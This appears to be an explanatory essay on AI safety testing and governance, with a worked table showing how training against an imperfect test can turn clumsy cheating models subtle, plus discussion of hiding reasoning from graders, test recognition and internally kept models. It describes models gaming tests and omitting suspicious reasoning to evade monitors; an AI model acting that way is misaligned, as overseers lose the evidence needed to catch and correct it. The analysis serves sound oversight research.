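Any test removes the faults it can detect and leaves the others. Suppose 100 candidate models include 90 honest ones, 8 clumsy cheats that a test catches 90% of the time, and 2 subtle cheats that it catches 10% of the time. The developer can discard every candidate that fails, or it can train the candidates against the test first and then discard those that fail. In this example, the training makes half the clumsy cheats honest and the other half subtle.

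| How the developer uses the test | Honest | Clumsy cheats | Subtle cheats | Cheats among the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 90 | 8 | 2 | 10% |
| To discard candidates | 90 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.8% |
| In training, then to discard candidates | 94 | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4% |

The objection is partly right, because discarding raises the share of remaining cheats that are subtle from 20% to 69%. But far fewer cheats remain, so the imperfect test is still worth using. Training against the test does worse than discarding because it makes some clumsy cheats subtle and others honest. This result depends on the invented conversion rate. If training made seven of the eight clumsy cheats honest, it would do slightly better than discarding alone.

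OpenAI's guidelines partly reflect this danger. They recommend penalising exploits during training but hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If graders punished suspicious reasoning, a model could learn to leave it out, and monitors would lose that evidence. The guidelines also say developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition at which a model should not move forward.

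A system can comply with a rule and still cause harm, even when no one intends to cheat. Harré describes a scheduling algorithm at Amazon that gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart. It complied with company policy and improved some measures of efficiency, but absences and safety incidents rose, and Amazon eventually abandoned it. Staff could see the fault because they had to work the shifts. When a model passes a test while hiding its failures, there may be nobody in a position to see them.

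### Do rules only move the pressure?

Developers and customers can use each level to get around a rule at another. A team can replace reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on successful attempts, a company can keep an unapproved model for internal research, and customers can move to a firm in another country. If rules only shifted selection pressure to other levels, governing one level would achieve nothing.

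Working around a restriction usually has a drawback, though. A model that a company can't sell brings in no subscription revenue, so its use in research has to justify its cost. A developer that leaves the EU loses European customers. If reinforcement learning produces better assistants, a developer that switches to fine-tuning on successful attempts ends up with worse ones. The remaining selection pressure may therefore be weaker, but a company with plenty of money from investors can afford to keep using a model that brings in no revenue.

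Displacement can also make matters worse. Strict release tests with no rules for internal use would give companies a reason to keep their most capable models for internal use, where fewer outsiders can examine them. If those models helped design the next training recipes, they could pass on their faults even if no customer had used them. A waiting period that covers internal research would slow this, and lineage records would help evaluators trace the faults. Both measures depend on the company disclosing every model it has trained, including those it never plans to sell.
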